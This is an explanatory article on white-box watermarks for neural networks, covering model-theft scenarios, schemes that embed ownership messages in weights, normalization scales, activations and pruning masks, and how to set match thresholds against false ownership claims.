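# White-box watermarks for neural networks: proving ownership of a stolen model after its structure has been changed

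## White-box watermarks and the thefts they are meant to prove

A white-box watermark is a secret message that the owner of a neural network writes into its weights, activations or structure. If a suspicious copy turns up, the owner or a verifier checking the owner's claim can inspect the copy's internals, try to read the message, and use it to argue that the copy came from the original. Researchers have been proposing such schemes since 2017.

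The motive for stealing a network is financial, because training a good one takes data, computing power and expertise, while copying the finished file takes almost none of these. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, treats a watermark as a way for the owner to recognize a stolen model and claim it after the theft. The watermark does not prevent the copying itself.

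### What is inside a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. Each number in the new list is computed by a neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the training examples. A thief wants the file that contains the trained weights and biases.

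Most neurons then apply an activation function to their sum. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Unlike weights, activations change with the input, so an owner who hides a message in them must also keep the inputs that reveal it.

Many layers in image networks are convolutional. A unit in such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and produces a map of numbers instead of a single number. The unit is called a channel, but it has the same role as a neuron in other layers. *DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights of a convolutional layer as a block with four dimensions: output channels, input channels, kernel height and kernel width. Many schemes write their message into particular positions in that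 block.

Many networks also use batch normalization. During training, it takes the sums a neuron produces over a batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. If someone multiplies all the neuron's incoming weights by 5, the average and standard deviation also grow fivefold, so the normalized result stays the same, as Zhao, Walters and Yu note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). After training, the network uses stored statistics instead of the batch's, so anyone who rescales the weights must also rescale those statistics.

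A small example network has two inputs, one layer of three ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The neurons have incoming weights (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, 1) and outgoing weights 1, 2 and −1. The output is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. For the input (1, 1), the neurons' weighted sums are 2 − 1 = 1, −1 + 3 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so the output is 1·1 + 2·2 − 1·2 = 3. For the input (0, 1), the sums are −1, 3 and 1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 1·0 + 2·3 − 1·1 = 5.

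### Three thefts

The most direct theft is to take the weight file, by breaking into a computer or bribing someone who works there. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered a break-in in early October 2026 which, for a limited set of accounts, reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). If the owner embeds the watermark only in the last stage of training, a thief who takes an incomplete model gets one without it. Mahmood (2026), from a policy institute that wants stronger government action, told the US Congress in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that stolen weights replicate a model's full capabilities exactly and are ready for use at once, which is true of any copied file. He also claims that states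 regularly steal the weights of leading models, but this rests on what unnamed insiders believe.

In other cases, someone obtains a copy legitimately and then passes it on or uses it against the terms of its license. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model, leaked by an employee of a business partner with early access. Later that year a team released Llama3-V, which derived from the openly available MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without crediting the original, and withdrew it after public criticism. In the Mistral case, using the same mark in every copy would have shown whose model it was but not which partner had leaked it. Boenisch points out that tracing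 a leak requires a different mark in each copy.

In the remaining kind of theft, the thief sends the model a large number of questions through its public interface and trains a new network on the answers, without ever touching the model's file. Researchers call this model extraction or distillation. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (Shetty, 2025) describes how an attacker can use it to build a rival to a service that turns text into lists of numbers, without access to the model's insides. According to the companies' own figures, relayed by the law and national security publication Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its model Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had a case of 100,000 queries. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six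 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this systematically since late 2024.

Someone who takes the model file or passes on a licensed copy has the original weights, and the white-box watermark is still there unless they alter those weights. Someone who imitates the model's answers has weights from a separate training run, and nothing guarantees that the mark carries over. Boenisch distinguishes imitations that only solve the same task from those that also reproduce the original's mistakes, but both kinds have their own weights. A white-box watermark is therefore mainly evidence about taken files and leaked copies, and mostly can't prove theft in the distillation campaigns in the news. A thief who holds the file can also distil it into a new network, but this takes training time and usually data, which are much of what the thief hoped to save by stealing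 the model.

### White-box marks, black-box marks and fingerprints

An owner who can only send inputs to a suspect model and read its answers needs a black-box watermark. Before release, the owner trains the network to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, such as labeling certain altered photographs of cats as airplanes. Later the owner sends those inputs to the suspect model and counts the odd answers, which an unrelated network is unlikely to give. This works even while the thief keeps the network behind a paid service, whereas a white-box mark is useless until someone compels the thief to give access to the network's internals. Boenisch considers such access unrealistic in many situations, and this is probably the most serious practical objection to white-box marks.

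The case for white-box marks is that they interfere less with the network's task and give the verifier more to examine. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds that teaching a network odd answers sometimes reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that methods for removing malicious hidden triggers may also remove black-box marks. Several schemes use both kinds of mark, so the owner can query a suspect model for initial evidence, then use the white-box mark to settle whether it was stolen after obtaining legal access to it.

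Fingerprinting compares the suspect model with the original without embedding anything. It uses features that training produced anyway, such as the weights, the activations, or the answers to a fixed set of probe questions, so it works for networks released without a watermark. But a fingerprint contains no message, so it cannot identify an owner or distinguish between two licensees with identical copies. The terminology is unsettled. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for the whole field and count watermarks as its "invasive" branch. Text watermarks, by contrast, are patterns in a language model's output, used to trace the text rather than the model.

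### Embedding, reading and comparing

Every white-box scheme has three phases. The owner first embeds the message, usually during training, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards weights or activations from which the message can be read. The owner then keeps a key, which records where the message is and how to turn the numbers there into bits. In the reading phase, the verifier applies the key to the suspect model. Yan and colleagues describe this step as a mask that selects certain weights or activations, followed by a transformation that converts them into a string of bits as long as the original message.

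The similarity is the share of the message's bits that agree, and the bit error rate (BER) is the share that disagree. A perfect match has a BER of 0%, while an unrelated network should have a BER of about 50%, because each bit has an even chance of agreeing. Pegoraro and colleagues count a scheme as defeated if the similarity falls to or near the level of guessing, or if the verifier cannot read the message at all, for example because the layer named in the key no longer has the expected shape.

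The small network can carry a toy watermark. The key could be the rule that each outgoing weight, taken in order, gives a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if it is negative. The weights 1, 2 and −1 then give the message 110, and the BER on an unaltered copy is 0%. This mark is worthless as evidence, because an unrelated network with random signs has a one in eight chance of giving the same three bits, so real messages have to be much longer.

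### What a good mark requires

A mark's capacity is the amount of information it can carry. Some marks carry no message and are only present or absent. A longer message can include the owner's signature or a customer's serial number, but it makes two other requirements harder to meet. These are fidelity, meaning that the network must do its task about as well as it would without the mark, and robustness, meaning that the mark must survive attempts to remove it. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes capacity, fidelity and robustness as the corners of a triangle. The simplest way to make a mark robust without harming the network is to spread it thinly over many weights, but this soon leaves no room for more bits. Another option is to use error-correcting codes, which let the verifier repair a few damaged bits.

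A mark also has to be reliable, meaning that the verifier should find the message when the suspect model is a copy. Reliability alone is easy to achieve. Boenisch gives the example of a test that declares every network stolen, which would catch every thief but also accuse every honest developer. The test must therefore also keep false alarms rare, a requirement many papers call integrity. *SoK* (2021), a study of watermarks for image classifiers, defines integrity to mean that models trained without access to the source model do not carry the mark. Yan and colleagues use "reliability" for both requirements.

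False ownership claims can arise by chance or by fraud. Pegoraro and colleagues argue that two honest owners are extremely unlikely to end up with the same message, since they would need the same starting weights and the same watermark settings. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a thief who embeds a second mark in the stolen network, or constructs a key afterward that appears to reveal a message there, and then disputes who came first.

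Finally, the mark should be secret, meaning that nobody without the key can detect it. A thief who knows which layer holds the message can alter only that layer. Secrecy gives less protection against a thief who can alter every layer within the two limits set by Yan and colleagues: removing the mark must take fewer resources than training a network from scratch, and it must not noticeably damage the network. The obvious alterations, such as deleting weights or training further, exceed one of these limits, but some alterations stay within both.

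### One function, many networks

Two networks f and f′ are functionally equivalent if they give the same output, f(x) = f′(x), for every possible input x, not just the test examples. Their weights or structure may differ.

If we list the small network's neurons in reverse order, the incoming weights become (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (2, −1). The outgoing weights must move with their neurons, so they become −1, 2 and 1. The input (1, 1) still gives −2 + 4 + 1 = 3, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

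The middle neuron can also be rescaled without changing the order. Dividing its incoming weights by 5 gives (−0.2, 0.6), and multiplying its outgoing weight by 5 gives 10. For the input (1, 1), its activation falls from 2 to 0.4, but its contribution to the output is still 4 and the output is still 3. This works for every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. It would fail with a negative factor. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same identity to derive this result for whole layers. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) points out that reordering is possible in many kinds of network, whereas rescaling depends on ReLU or a similar function.

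A layer of 64 neurons can be reordered in about 10^89 ways without changing the network's function, and each neuron can also be rescaled by any positive factor. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve both the function and the architecture of some ReLU networks. Other networks allow more. A thief can also change the architecture by adding neurons that have no effect on the output.

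Reading activations instead of weights does not obviously solve the problem, since the middle neuron's activation has just changed from 2 to 0.4. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed that two-layer networks without an activation function can solve the same task with almost arbitrary hidden-layer activations. They could even choose a network whose activations formed an elephant when plotted as points. The activations can vary less if the network must also tolerate small random errors in its weights, so practical networks may be more constrained.

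In the reordered network, the toy mark's outgoing weights are −1, 2 and 1, so the key gives 011 instead of 110. Two of the three bits are wrong, although the network still computes the same function. Rescaling does no harm here, because dividing or multiplying by 5 leaves every sign alone, but a key that depended on the size of the weights would have failed there too. Published schemes are far more elaborate, but *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dependence in the mainstream ones: their verifiers read "index-ordered parameters", numbers identified by their position in the file. In 2023, Yan and colleagues had exploited that dependence to defeat nine schemes without any loss in what the networks could do. Jiang and colleagues argue that the damage is reversible. Both results depend on whether a scheme's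 verifier reads a property of the function or of one way of writing it down.

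## Choosing where to write the mark and embedding it

The nine schemes that Yan and colleagues defeated store their messages in different parts of a network. Three use the weights of a convolutional layer, three use the scale factors in normalization layers, two use activations, and one uses the pattern of weights that pruning has removed. The location determines what the owner must keep as a key, how many bits fit, and what a thief would have to disturb. Nearly all the tests date from 2017 to the early 2020s and used small image networks, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would lose if it were marked.

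### Averaged weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first scheme, and most later schemes reuse its methods. The owner picks one convolutional layer to carry the message. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input to the layer, would be a poor choice because people who adapt a network to a new task often discard them.

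Suppose the chosen layer has L output channels, D input channels and kernels of S × S weights. A thief can reorder the output channels like any other neurons, so the verifier first averages the weights over all L of them. Two channels with weights (1, 4) and (3, 0) average to (2, 2) in either order. This leaves one number for each kernel position and input channel, which the verifier writes as a single list w of M = S × S × D numbers. The list still depends on the order of the input channels, which is determined by the previous layer.

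The key consists of the layer's name and a secret matrix X, with one row of M numbers for each bit of the message. The verifier reads the message by computing sign(Xw). For each bit, this means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in that bit's row and adding up the products. A sum of zero or more gives a 1, and a negative sum gives a 0.

In the small network from the previous section, the three outgoing weights can serve as w = (1, 2, −1), without averaging, because there is only one output. Let X have the rows (1, −1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). Multiplying X by w gives 1 − 2 = −1, 2 + 2 = 4, 4 − 1 = 3 and −1 − 1 = −2. The signs of these values give the message 0110.

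A real owner does not settle for whatever message the weights happen to give. The owner chooses the message b and the matrix X before training, holds both fixed, and lets training bend the weights to fit. The training objective becomes

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w),

where E₀ is the usual penalty for mistakes on the task, E_R is a penalty for bits that are wrong or only just right, and λ sets the balance between the two. Uchida and colleagues set λ to 0.01. For E_R they used a standard penalty called cross-entropy:

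E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

Here yⱼ is the sum for bit j after the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

For the message 0110, the sums −1, 4, 3 and −2 add 0.31, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13 to the penalty, for a total of 0.51. All four bits are already right, but training would keep pushing the sums away from zero, which gives each bit some margin against later damage. If the owner wanted 1110 instead, the first sum would have the wrong sign and would add 1.31. That part of the penalty pushes the weights along the first row of the key, (1, −1, 0), raising the first weight and lowering the second until the first is at least as large as the second.

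Uchida and colleagues tried this on an image classifier called a wide residual network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They wrote 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights and compared three kinds of key. In the "direct" key, each row selects one weight, so the bit is that weight's sign. In the "diff" key, each row subtracts one weight from another. In the random key, every entry of X is drawn from a normal distribution, so each bit depends a little on all 576 weights.

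| Key | Test error | Embedding penalty left after training |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Diff | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

The random key's slight gain in accuracy amounts to seven test images in 10,000 and is almost certainly noise, but its much lower embedding penalty is real. A row of 576 random numbers has a length of about 24, so moving w by 0.1 in that direction, or about 0.004 per weight, changes the sum by 2.4. With the direct key, a single weight would have to move by 2.4 to have the same effect. The direct key therefore left a visible peak near 2 in the distribution of the layer's weights, which a suspicious thief could spot, while the random key barely changed the distribution.

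All of these messages were strings of 256 ones. With a random key, such a message is no easier than any other, because reversing the signs in a row of the key turns a 1 into a 0 and leaves the row just as random. But using all ones with the direct key pushed all the chosen weights the same way, which probably made the peak more conspicuous.

The message has to be embedded while the network is learning its task. Uchida and colleagues also tried editing a finished network, changing w as little as possible and ignoring the task. At one setting, this left 32% of the bits wrong and still raised the test error to 8.52%. At the weakest setting that embedded every bit correctly, the error was 10.57%. Training works better because a large network has many sets of weights that do the task about equally well, and the extra penalty only has to steer training toward a set that also encodes the message.

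The mark can also be embedded after the first round of training. When they trained a finished network again, the test error was 7.70% with the mark and 7.66% without it. They got a similar result without labeled data by training the network to match its own earlier outputs. An owner could therefore finish one network and then embed a different message in each customer's copy. In their test, the second round was as long as the first, so repeating it for every customer would take a lot of computation.

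The message should also have fewer bits than w has weights. In the small network, which has four bits to embed in three weights, two of the 16 possible messages can't be embedded. Rows 1 and 3 of its key add up to the same vector as rows 2 and 4, so the first and third sums have the same total as the second and fourth, whatever the weights are. The message 1010 would need the first and third sums to be at least zero and the second and fourth to be negative, so the totals couldn't be equal. The message 0101 is impossible for the same reason. In the layer with 576 averaged weights, the embedding penalty stayed below 0.001 for messages of up to 512 bits, then rose to 0.067 at 1,024 bits and 0.535 at 2,048.

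Uchida and colleagues also saw the scheme's main weakness. They noted that the mark might be impossible to detect after "network morphism", a family of methods that change a network's shape while preserving its function. They left this problem for future work, and Yan and colleagues published their attack six years later.

### A learned reader

The random key leaves the weights looking normal to the eye, but a classifier can still detect the mark. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks for each of three schemes: Uchida's, an activation scheme called DeepSigns, and their own with its hiding step switched off. A detector trained on the weights distinguished marked from unmarked networks more than 90% of the time for every scheme. The test is generous to the thief, who would have to know the training data, the architecture and the marked layer,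 and train about two thousand networks.

RIGA builds such a detector into the embedding. While the main network learns its task, the detector learns to distinguish its weights from those of ordinary networks, and training penalizes the main network whenever the detector succeeds. The marked weights should end up looking like any others. The detector receives the weights sorted by size, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. With this hiding step, detection rates rarely rose above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The step also works with the two older schemes.

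The other change is to the key. Instead of the matrix X, the owner keeps a small three-layer neural network that takes in the marked layer's weights and outputs the message. Wang and Kerschbaum train this reader alongside the main network, so each adapts to the other. With only that training, the reader could score perfectly by outputting the right message whatever the weights are. To prevent this, they also train it on the weights of unmarked networks, each paired with a random message to output. They trained 500 unmarked networks for each task, which is feasible for networks that recognize handwritten digits but hardly for one that takes weeks to train.

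A learned reader also lifts the limit on capacity. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded either 256 bits or a color logo of 128 × 128 pixels (49,152 numbers). They explain that this is possible because training can adjust the reader's weights as well as the network's. But the logo is weaker evidence than it looks, since much of it may be stored in the reader, which the owner supplies. To test for this, they had two imaginary owners, Alice and Bob, put the same logo into two networks with identical designs and training data. Alice's reader recovered only an extremely blurred image from Bob's network. The result is encouraging, but it covers one pair of networks and gives no rate of false matches.

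The mark had little effect on accuracy. On digit recognition, accuracy fell from 97.92% to 97.80% with the 256 bits and to 97.32% with the logo. On judging whether a review was favorable, it fell from 83.89% to 83.33% and 83.12%, respectively. On classifying faces by gender, it rose from 95.05% to 96.15% with the 256 bits. Wang and Kerschbaum attribute this rise to the extra penalties, which discourage the network from memorizing its training examples. The unmarked networks had no comparable restraint, so the comparison makes the mark look slightly less harmful to accuracy than it is.

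### Only the largest weights

*Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals* (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021) simplifies the procedure for reading the mark. The mark depends on a few important weights, because changing few weights does less harm to the network and a thief can't disturb important ones without damaging the stolen model.

Yan and colleagues describe how a verifier reads the mark. The verifier flattens the layer's weights into a list, averages neighboring values to shorten it, and arranges the result in rows. In each row, the verifier averages only a fixed share of the values, those furthest from zero, and the sign of that average gives the bit. For example, if a row contains 0.2, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.4 and the share is one half, the verifier averages −0.7 and 0.4 to get −0.15, so the bit is 0. Averaging the whole row would give 0.05 and a bit of 1.

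This procedure uses no secret matrix or images. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage in a dispute, because a forger has no key to adjust until it yields the message he wants. However, anyone who knows the method and guesses the layer and settings can read the mark, and can then check whether an attempt to remove it has worked.

### The signs of normalization scales

Normalization layers usually do one more thing after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They multiply each channel's result by a scale γ and add a shift β, both of which the network learns in training:

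x̂ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Each channel has one scale, which can be positive or negative. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) write one bit into each sign. They designed the scheme for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They mark the generator because it is the valuable part.

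Their embedding penalty, called the sign loss, adds up

max(γ₀ − γᵢbᵢ, 0)

over all channels, where bᵢ is the wanted sign, +1 or −1, and γ₀ is a small positive constant. Suppose γ₀ is 0.1 and the wanted sign is positive. A scale of −0.3 then costs 0.4, a scale of 0.05 costs 0.05, and a scale of 0.3 costs nothing. Training therefore pushes each scale to the right side of zero and a little beyond, and after that the penalty no longer affects it.

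To read the mark, the verifier takes the signs in order and converts each group of eight to a text character. Each channel holds one bit. DCGAN, a small image generator, has marked layers of 256, 128 and 64 channels, so it can hold 448 bits, or 56 characters. SRGAN, which sharpens low-resolution pictures, can hold 2,112 bits, and CycleGAN, which turns pictures of one kind into another, can hold 5,248. In one example, Ong and colleagues embedded the word "EXAMPLE". A thief who converted the signs to text could also read the word, so an owner who wants secrecy should encrypt the message first.

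The sign loss comes from an earlier scheme by Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*. They suggest why such signs should last. If later training shrinks a scale toward zero, the channel's output shrinks too, and so does the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. The scale would then stall before it could change sign. They offer no proof, and the argument is doubtful for a scale that training adjusts directly, as in the GAN scheme, because the gradient for γ depends on the channel's normalized value and on the layers after it, but not on the size of γ. A simpler reason is that even small changes to the scales noticeably harm the network, as Yan and colleagues report from earlier work, so a thief who alters them carelessly loses accuracy.

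### Scales that depend on a passport

In all the schemes so far, the network works equally well whatever key someone presents, and this leaves room for forged keys. Fan and colleagues wanted the network to fail without the right key. Their key is a "passport", a secret block of numbers with the same shape as the layer's input. Training does not set the scales and shifts directly. Instead, the network computes them by passing the passport through the layer's own weights W and averaging the result for each channel:

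γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ), β = Avg(W ∗ P_β),

where ∗ is the convolution operation and P_γ and P_β are the two halves of the passport. The sign loss then acts on these computed scales, so the message ends up in the way the weights respond to the passport.

We can see the effect in the small network if we leave out the normalization and the shifts. The passport (1, 1) gives the three neurons the sums 1, 2 and 2, as the input (1, 1) did. These sums are the scales, and all are positive, so the message is 111. The input (0, 1) gives the weighted sums −1, 3 and 1. Scaling turns them into −1, 6 and 2, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 0 + 2·6 − 2 = 10. If someone presents the wrong passport (−1, 1), the scales become −3, 4 and 0. With the same input and weights, the scaled sums are then 3, 12 and 0, and the output changes to 3 + 2·12 − 0 = 27.

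In the experiments, random wrong passports reduced accuracy to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. This is no better than guessing. Fan and colleagues also wrote "this is an example signature" into AlexNet, an image classifier. It scored 90.89% with the right signature, against 91.12% for an unmarked network. With a garbled but recognizable version it scored about 83%, and with a completely wrong one about 11%. A forger who computes a passport by optimization gets much higher accuracy than one who guesses.

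A passport can be random noise, but Fan and colleagues prefer one with a visible link to the owner. They run a set of pictures, which could include a company logo, through a trained network of the same design and record the activations at every layer. For each marked layer, they pick one picture's activations at random. With 20 pictures and three marked layers there are only 8,000 combinations, so the protection depends on keeping the pictures themselves secret. Each channel holds one bit, so the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, which has 256 channels, can hold 32 characters.

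The owner can deliver the passport with the network or keep it private. Delivering it makes each use take about 10% longer and requires every customer to guard the secret. To keep it private, the owner alternates training between a public version of the network with ordinary learned scales, which customers receive, and a private version with scales computed from the passport. This more than doubled the training time. In a dispute, the verifier puts the passport layers into the suspect network, then checks that the signs of the scales encode the message and that the network is still accurate. Fan and colleagues also describe a variant that adds a black-box mark.

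The private scheme also reduced accuracy indirectly, because it did not work with batch normalization and had to use group normalization instead, which computes fresh averages for each image over groups of channels. On CIFAR-100, this switch lowered the accuracy of an unmarked ResNet-18, another standard image classifier, from 76.25% to 72.06%. Adding a private passport did not lower it further, and the marked model scored 72.15%.

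Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, found why Fan's scheme loses accuracy with batch normalization and largely fixed the problem. When they kept batch normalization in the scheme, the public version of ResNet-18 scored 21.99% on CIFAR-10 instead of 95.15%. The passport's scales and the public scales produce quite different activations, so a single set of stored averages cannot suit both. Zhang and colleagues store separate averages for each version. They also put two small trainable layers between the passport's result and the final scale, so the scale can adapt to the task. The verifier reads the signs of both the scales and the shifts before those layers, which gives two bits per channel.

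With these changes, the public network scored 74.40% on CIFAR-100, against 76.60% for an unmarked one. Most of the improvement came from the separate averages, since the score was still 73.84% without the two extra layers. In the same comparison, Fan's scheme with group normalization scored 67.19%, well below the 72.15% that Fan and colleagues had reported, probably because they put passports only in the last block of the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues used them in every layer by default. Zhang and colleagues' own scheme also did better with fewer marked layers, reaching 76.22% when they marked only the last three normalization layers. That is only about 0.4 points below the unmarked network, but it leaves fewer places in which to find the message.

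By default, Zhang and colleagues gave half of the training to the private version. When they cut this to 10% in a test on recognizing three-dimensional shapes, the accuracy of both versions hardly changed.

*CHIP* (2025), which bases its passports on a cryptographic tool called a chameleon hash, describes matching the signs of the private scales to the message as a strong constraint that can seriously degrade both the public and private versions. The two versions share their convolution weights, and the private scales are computed from those weights, so forcing the scales to take particular signs also changes the features that the public version uses.

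### Activations on secret inputs

DeepSigns (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2019) applies Uchida's procedure to activations instead of weights. The owner's key includes a set of secret inputs as well as the layer's name and the matrix X. The verifier feeds these inputs to the suspect network and averages the activations at the chosen layer. These averages replace w, and the message is again the sign of each row's sum.

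For the small network, let the secret inputs be (1, 1) and (0, 1). The activations are (1, 2, 2) for the first and (0, 3, 1) for the second, so the averages are (0.5, 2.5, 1.5). The same key gives the sums −2, 3.5, 6.5 and 1, so the message is 0111.

The real scheme describes activations with a Gaussian mixture, a model in which numbers cluster around several centers and each cluster follows a bell curve. One extra penalty in training pulls the activations toward this pattern, and a second moves the centers until they yield the message. The designers presumably chose the centers to carry the message because each is an average over its cluster, which is steadier than the activation for any single input.

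Supporters of activation marks argue that the message depends on data as well as weights, so it should be harder to disturb by changing the weights. Wang and Kerschbaum found that DeepSigns, an activation mark, changed the distribution of the weights less than the other two schemes they tested, but their detector still found it more than 90% of the time. Yan and colleagues object that activations come in the same number and order as the layer's neurons, so a thief who rearranges the neurons rearranges the activations too.

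The other activation scheme, IPR-IC, protects networks that caption pictures. Lim and colleagues designed it because earlier schemes, meant for image classifiers, noticeably worsened the captions. A captioning network of this type produces one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. The owner picks a secret picture and trains the network so that certain entries of the hidden state take chosen signs when it processes that picture. To check a suspect network, the verifier shows it the picture and reads one bit directly from the sign of each selected entry, without using a matrix.

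This works because entries of the hidden state in such a network can be positive or negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so their signs alone could not encode a message. A mark in the activations of a ReLU layer therefore needs a key with some negative entries, such as the matrix in DeepSigns.

### The pattern of removed weights

The last of the nine schemes stores the mark in which weights exist rather than in their values. Researchers have found that a large network often contains a much smaller one, called a winning ticket, that can be trained to do nearly as well. The name comes from the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that such networks exist. A mask of ones and zeros records which weights belong to the smaller network. Finding a good mask takes a lot of computation, so the mask is itself worth stealing, and Chen and colleagues proposed hiding the owner's message in it.

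The message is a QR code. To keep the number of changes down, the owner finds the parts of the mask that already resemble the code most closely, then changes the ones and zeros there until they match it. The verifier selects the same parts of the suspect network's mask, averages them into a square grid, turns each average into a black or white cell by its sign, and scans the result. As Yan and colleagues write the formula, a cell counts as empty only if the network has lost every weight that goes into it, because a mask has no negative entries to cancel the positive ones.

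The smallest standard QR code is a grid of 21 × 21 cells. Many of these cells help the scanner locate and orient the code or repair errors, so the message is much shorter than 441 bits. The error correction lets the code tolerate some damage, and a picture of a company's QR code is easier to show to a judge than a string of bits from a secret matrix. But the scanner needs a complete square, so if the suspect network's layers have grown, someone must trim the grid to the right size before scanning it.

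An owner could also write a message into the sizes of the layers. For instance, when removing whole channels from a network, the owner could take an even number out of a layer to write a 0 and an odd number to write a 1. The verifier would only have to count channels to read the message. If a search program designs the network, the owner could fix some of the design choices in advance to encode the message. Further training would not change these marks because they do not depend on the value of any weight, but adding a single channel to a layer would flip a bit.

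### What each reader takes for granted

The table lists what must stay the same for the verifier to read each mark. A thief can change every item in the middle column without changing the network's outputs. In the last column, the figures for the two activation marks and the pruning mask come from the networks that Yan and colleagues rebuilt. They reported scores only for marked networks, so those three figures show how well the marked networks perform but not how marking changed their performance.

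| Carrier | What must stay fixed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, random matrix as key | Number and order of the input channels, and their sizes relative to each other | None measurable: 8.04% error without the mark, 7.97% with it |
| Weights, learned reader | The same, and roughly the actual values of the weights | From 0.8 points lost to 1.1 points gained |
| Largest weights only | Positions in the flattened list, and which values are largest | Small by design, since few weights change |
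| Signs of normalization scales | Number and order of the channels, and the sign of each scale | No loss of image quality, according to the designers |
| Scales from a private passport | Number and order of the channels, and the sign of each one's response to the passport | About 4 points on CIFAR-100, from the change of normalization |
| Passport with separate averages | The same | 2.2 points on CIFAR-100, or 0.4 with three marked layers |
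| Average activations on secret inputs | Number and order of the neurons, and the relative sizes of their activations | 89.94% on CIFAR-10 with the mark |
| Hidden state of a captioning network | Length and order of the hidden state, and the sign of each entry | 72.06 on BLEU-1, a score for matching words in human captions, with the mark |
| QR code in a pruning mask | Size of the mask, and the position of each removed weight | About 66.4% on CIFAR-100 with the mark |

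## Setting the match threshold and preventing forged claims

A thief's alterations may flip some of the message's bits, so the verifier has to decide how many errors to allow in a match. Allowing more errors lets the verifier detect more altered copies, but it also makes an unrelated network more likely to match by chance.

### The chance that an unrelated network passes

Suppose each bit read from an unrelated network is a fair coin toss, independent of the others. All 2ⁿ readings of an n-bit message are then equally likely. The number of readings with exactly j errors is C(n, j), the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. The chance of at most k errors is therefore

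P = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

which statisticians call a binomial tail.

For a four-bit message with one error allowed, P is (1 + 4)/16, or 31%. For 128 bits with 25 errors allowed, P is 9.7 × 10⁻¹³, about one in a trillion, even though almost one bit in five can be wrong. Near 25 errors, each additional error allowed makes a false match roughly four times as likely.

*Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (2017) used the same coin model for a black-box watermark but acknowledged that a precise analysis covering every model's behavior was unrealistic.

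### A threshold made for measuring removal

Yan and colleagues allowed far more errors when they tested the nine schemes. With each scheme, they embedded the text "this is my signature", which is 20 characters, or 160 bits. For Uchida's scheme, they counted the mark as present up to a BER of 43.86%, or 70 errors. If the bits were fair and independent, an unrelated network would produce 80 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A limit of 70 is about one and a half standard deviations below that average, so about 7% of unrelated readings would pass. To bring the chance below one in a million, the limit could be at most 49 errors, a BER of 31%.

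They took their method from *SoK*, in which Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys of 100 bits each for every scheme and used them to read 30 unmarked networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 20 trained on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues then fitted a normal curve to the number of matching bits and set the threshold so that only 5% of the area under the curve lay above it. The method is therefore designed to accept a false match in about one of every twenty readings. The fitted curve probably accounts for the small difference between 5% and 7%.

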